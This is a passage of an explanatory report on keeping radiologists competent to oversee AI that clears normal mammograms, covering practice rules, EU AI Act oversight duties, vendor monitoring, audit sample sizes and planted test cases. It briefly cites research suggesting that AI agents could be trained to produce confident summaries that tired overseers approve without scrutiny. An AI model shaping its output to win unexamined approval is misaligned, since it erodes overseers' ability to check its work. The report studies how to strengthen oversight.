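Radiology could also hire fewer beginners. Norway's breast centres have 70.7 radiologist posts, and about 2.2 would fall vacant each year if radiologists left at Britain's annual rate of 3.1%. The centres could then make the whole estimated saving from clearing, 4.1 person-years, by leaving vacancies unfilled for less than two years. Nobody would be dismissed, but doctors who finished training in those years would find fewer jobs. In a country where more than a third of departments had already frozen hiring for lack of money, those doctors could not tell whether they had missed out on a post because of the software or the budget.

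## Rules and checks meant to keep human overseers competent

A hospital that stops hiring radiologists has fewer people who can take over if its AI fails, and the ones it keeps may be out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automatic equipment in industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge wrote that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks. Usually people have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may be out of practice after years of watching. It also requires more skill than normal operation, because something is already wrong with the plant.

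Watching is difficult too, because people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Supervisors also need to know the work, or they won't understand what they are looking at. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, repeats this point.

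Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by doing the work by hand, and that later operators would lack them. Radiology is at a similar stage, since today's radiologists trained on the full range of images. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Gan and Gan's model explains why an organisation might spend the least on training for those systems.

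People can take over screening more easily than a plant or an aircraft, because a mammogram can wait until the next day, while a pilot may have only seconds or minutes to work out what is happening. Bainbridge also noted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice from their ordinary work. The mammograms that AI defers give radiologists similar practice with doubtful images, but not with plainly normal ones.

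### Rules that require practice

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires American nuclear reactor operators at power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties. Gan and Gan add that operators take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

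A reactor operator's seven shifts a quarter come to 56 hours, about a tenth of a full-time job. Reading England's minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year takes about 17 hours a quarter at PRAIM's average of 50 seconds each. Requalifying is also quicker in radiology, because the 240 supervised examinations that an American radiologist may need take about four hours at a minute each. Hours are a crude comparison, though, since a reactor operator may have little to do for a whole shift, while a radiologist makes about 70 decisions an hour.

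The rule for airline pilots is looser. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, which can be done in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule sets no minimum for how much of this flying must be manual.

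The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a 2016 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA had encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. But Gan and Gan report that the auditors found the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and could not easily tell how often they did it. A pilot could therefore meet the 90-day rule while losing manual flying skill.

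Minimum reading volumes in mammography have the same gap. A radiologist who reads 5,000 deferred mammograms a year meets the English minimum without seeing any that the AI would have cleared. To protect a programme's ability to return to full reading, a regulator would also have to require some practice on ordinary mammograms or test radiologists on them.

A newer American rule drops the fixed number of shifts for some reactors. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that certain designs do not rely on people for their core safety functions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, operators of these plants still take examinations, but each plant designs its own programme for keeping them proficient. The people running a screening programme could argue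 for similar freedom if they had another safe way to handle an AI failure, such as a second, independent AI.

### Competence in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum amount of practice for the people who oversee AI. As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they can work without it. For example, a hospital might appoint a well-qualified radiologist and never again test how well she reads scans without AI.

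These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is also hard to apply to cases that the AI clears without human review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the abilities that the Act expects of overseers, which include interpreting the AI's output and overriding it. An overseer can't override the AI's decision on a mammogram that no person sees. For cleared cases, oversight has to mean monitoring the system as a whole and being able to stop it.

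Some researchers doubt that rules requiring human oversight achieve much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

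Later work accepts that human oversight often fails but tries to improve it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux calls for institutions that plan for unreliable overseers. He also distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who correct one. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions.

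A radiologist reading a deferred mammogram takes part in the decision and can meet all of these conditions. For cleared mammograms she lacks the information, unless the programme gives her some to reread. Green's demand for evidence would help here, because before relying on its radiologists as a backup, a programme would have to show how well they read without the AI, using tests like those Gan and Gan propose.

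### Monitoring cases that nobody reads

Vara monitors its AI with ATMON, which tracks each site's threshold, changes in mammography machines, daily performance, and cancer detection and recall rates. Vara (2025), announcing an earlier certificate, says it monitors every prediction and links each one to clinical outcomes. According to MedTech Dive, Vara says the system helped it meet the AI Act's requirement for continuous human oversight, so the Act may be influencing products before its deadlines.

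Software of this kind should detect some failures quickly. At a site that screens 2,000 women a month and normally clears 57% of them, chance would rarely move that share by more than about two percentage points. If a new machine raised it to 65%, the change would be obvious within a month.

Missed cancers are much harder to detect because chance can hide a small shortfall, as in the invented programme. If the AI began to miss one more cancer a month at this site, the site would find about 137 a year instead of 149, a difference no larger than ordinary variation. Follow-up of the women would eventually reveal many of the missed cancers, but that can take two or three years.

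Vara compares its product to an autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when to take back control. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm also applies to ATMON. If a failure leaves the share of cleared cases unchanged and causes only a few extra missed cancers, ATMON may not detect the failure, and radiologists have no other warning.

Returning a site to full reading protects only the women it screens from then on, so the programme also has to decide how many earlier examinations to reread. At this site, a year of cleared mammograms would be about 13,600. Rereading them all would take one reader roughly 150 hours at 39 seconds each, the time PRAIM's radiologists spent on such examinations. That is a lot of work, but it is possible because the images still exist.

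In late November 2026 Lunit, another maker of breast imaging AI, introduced similar software that shows sites how their AI is performing and how their main screening figures change over time, according to Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026). Both companies monitor their own products, so a screening programme has good reason to reread some scans itself.

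### How many cleared cases to reread

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that in October the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. In the pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

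Whether 500 reviews are enough depends on how common and how serious the mistakes are. If an AI makes a mistake in a share p of cases, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers find no mistakes in n cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the mistake rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 cases, the limit is 0.6%, or about one mistake in 167 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since patients usually notice a bad reaction and can stop using the cream.

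In breast screening, 500 rereads that found no missed cancers would prove almost nothing. Only about 0.6% of the women in the invented programme have cancer, so even software that called every mammogram normal would have a 5% chance of passing this check. The table shows what larger audits could establish, again at 39 seconds of reading time per image.

| Cleared mammograms reread, with no missed cancer found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Time for one reader |
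|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 33 hours |
| 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 195 hours |

In the invented programme, the AI misses one cancer in every 6,000 mammograms it clears. To confirm that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 6,000, radiologists would have to reread 18,000 cleared mammograms and find no missed cancers. But an AI with exactly that miss rate would have an average of three misses among them. It would need to miss only about one in 26,000 to have an even chance of a clean result. If the audit did find three misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 1 in 2,300. That would still be low enough for a programme that accepts 1 in 2,000, so an audit can be useful even if it finds some misses.

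The calculation also assumes that the people rereading the images see every cancer. In the American study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of cancers in their normal work. If the rereaders missed the same share, the programme would need about 25,700 clean rereads instead of 18,000. Some cancers are invisible even to a careful reader, so the audit can only set an upper limit on how many visible ones the AI misses.

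A large national programme could manage to reread 18,000 cleared mammograms. If German sites cleared 85,000 a month, that would be about a fifth of one month's total. A single site clearing 1,100 a month would need more than 16 months, even if it reread every one. Combining sites shortens the wait but can hide a failure on one make of machine, such as the one in the Swiss study. If the 18,000 images came equally from five makes, each make would have 3,600, enough to establish a limit of only 1 in 1,200.

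A programme could find more missed cancers per hour by rereading the cleared mammograms closest to the threshold than by rereading a random sample. But the rule of three requires a random sample, and rereading only borderline images would never reveal the cancers that the AI missed with high confidence. It makes sense to do some of both.

### Keeping readers in practice

The rereads would also give radiologists practice on ordinary mammograms. In the earlier example of a programme screening 100,000 women, AI removed 127,200 readings a year and left enough work for 14 readers to meet the English minimum. Rereading 18,000 cleared mammograms would use about 14% of that saving and give each of the 14 readers nearly 1,300 plainly normal mammograms a year. Mixing these into the normal worklist without a label would discourage readers from rushing them.

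Another option is regular sessions without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted work. Pilots' manual flying is linked to their recent practice, which supports the idea. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. Among doctors who alternated between working with and without AI, unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Researchers have yet to test how much unaided practice is enough for radiologists whose AI clears cases.

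A screening site could start by switching off automatic clearing for one week a year as a drill. If it screens 500 women that week, two readers would have about 285 extra examinations to read, roughly six hours of work between them. The drill would show whether the site had enough people and whether they recalled far too many healthy women. It would reveal little about missed cancers, because the extra examinations would usually contain none.

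Simulation has stronger evidence as a way to teach specific medical skills. Its main limit in industry, as Bainbridge pointed out, is that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses, and using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. This limit matters less in mammography, because a radiologist can read an image without knowing why the AI failed. But good results from teaching new skills don't show that occasional exercises can preserve a skill an experienced radiologist no longer uses.

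A programme could also give trainees some easy cases. This would restore the variety they lose when AI clears most normal mammograms, and the AI could still report each result without waiting for them. However, a trainee's reading is a weak check on the AI, and a supervisor would have to spend time on feedback. Stored mammograms with known outcomes are better for teaching. Live cases have a clearer advantage over stored ones in insurance, where beginners also have to learn to talk to claimants.

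Planted cases are more useful for testing overseers than for improving their performance. Airport X-ray machines can add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an AI's output and giving people who miss them a break or more training. Evans and colleagues did something similar with mammograms in ordinary clinical work, so the method is practical in radiology. But in the simulated screening experiment described earlier, planted cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double reading.

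Planting too many AI errors could also backfire. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A programme can avoid this by planting old cancers as ordinary deferred cases rather than as AI mistakes.

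The same images can test the AI. Running a few hundred old cancer images through it every day would reveal a faulty software update, but not a problem with a new mammography machine, because none of the old images came from that machine.

### Designing the work around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps for a user and often ask for approval along the way. Users tire of these requests and stop paying attention. If developers treat the approvals as a sign of good work, they may train the next version to produce confident summaries that people approve without much thought. A similar loop could arise in screening if hurried readings of deferred mammograms become training data for the next AI.

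Many of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would suit deferred cases. A radiologist could record her own opinion before seeing the AI's, which would reduce the AI's influence on it and show how well she reads alone. A programme could also check whether reading times fall while the rate of agreement with the AI stays the same. Faster reading can come from experience rather than less careful reading, so this check works better alongside planted cases, where a miss is direct evidence of a problem. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use it to judge staff.

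Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to remove targets that discourage careful checking, such as payment per scan. Their position draws on decades of research into automation, but they do not test the proposals as a package. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, so hospitals may have trouble keeping those designs in place.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight will still be necessary even if AI becomes better aligned, because current safety rules depend on it and flexible systems will always fail sometimes. This argument is less convincing for a narrow task such as clearing mammograms, where an independent second AI might eventually be a better backup than a radiologist.

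In a survey of American health workers reported by Lenharo in July 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Hospitals have begun to respond to this risk. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that the American hospital group Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

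Vetting a tool before trainees use it is sensible, but only repeated tests without the AI can show how their skills change over the following years, and a hospital has to decide which skills to test. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and said that part of his job is to think about which skills doctors need to retain. If a screening programme's backup plan is for radiologists to read every mammogram, one of those skills is reading ordinary mammograms at normal speed.
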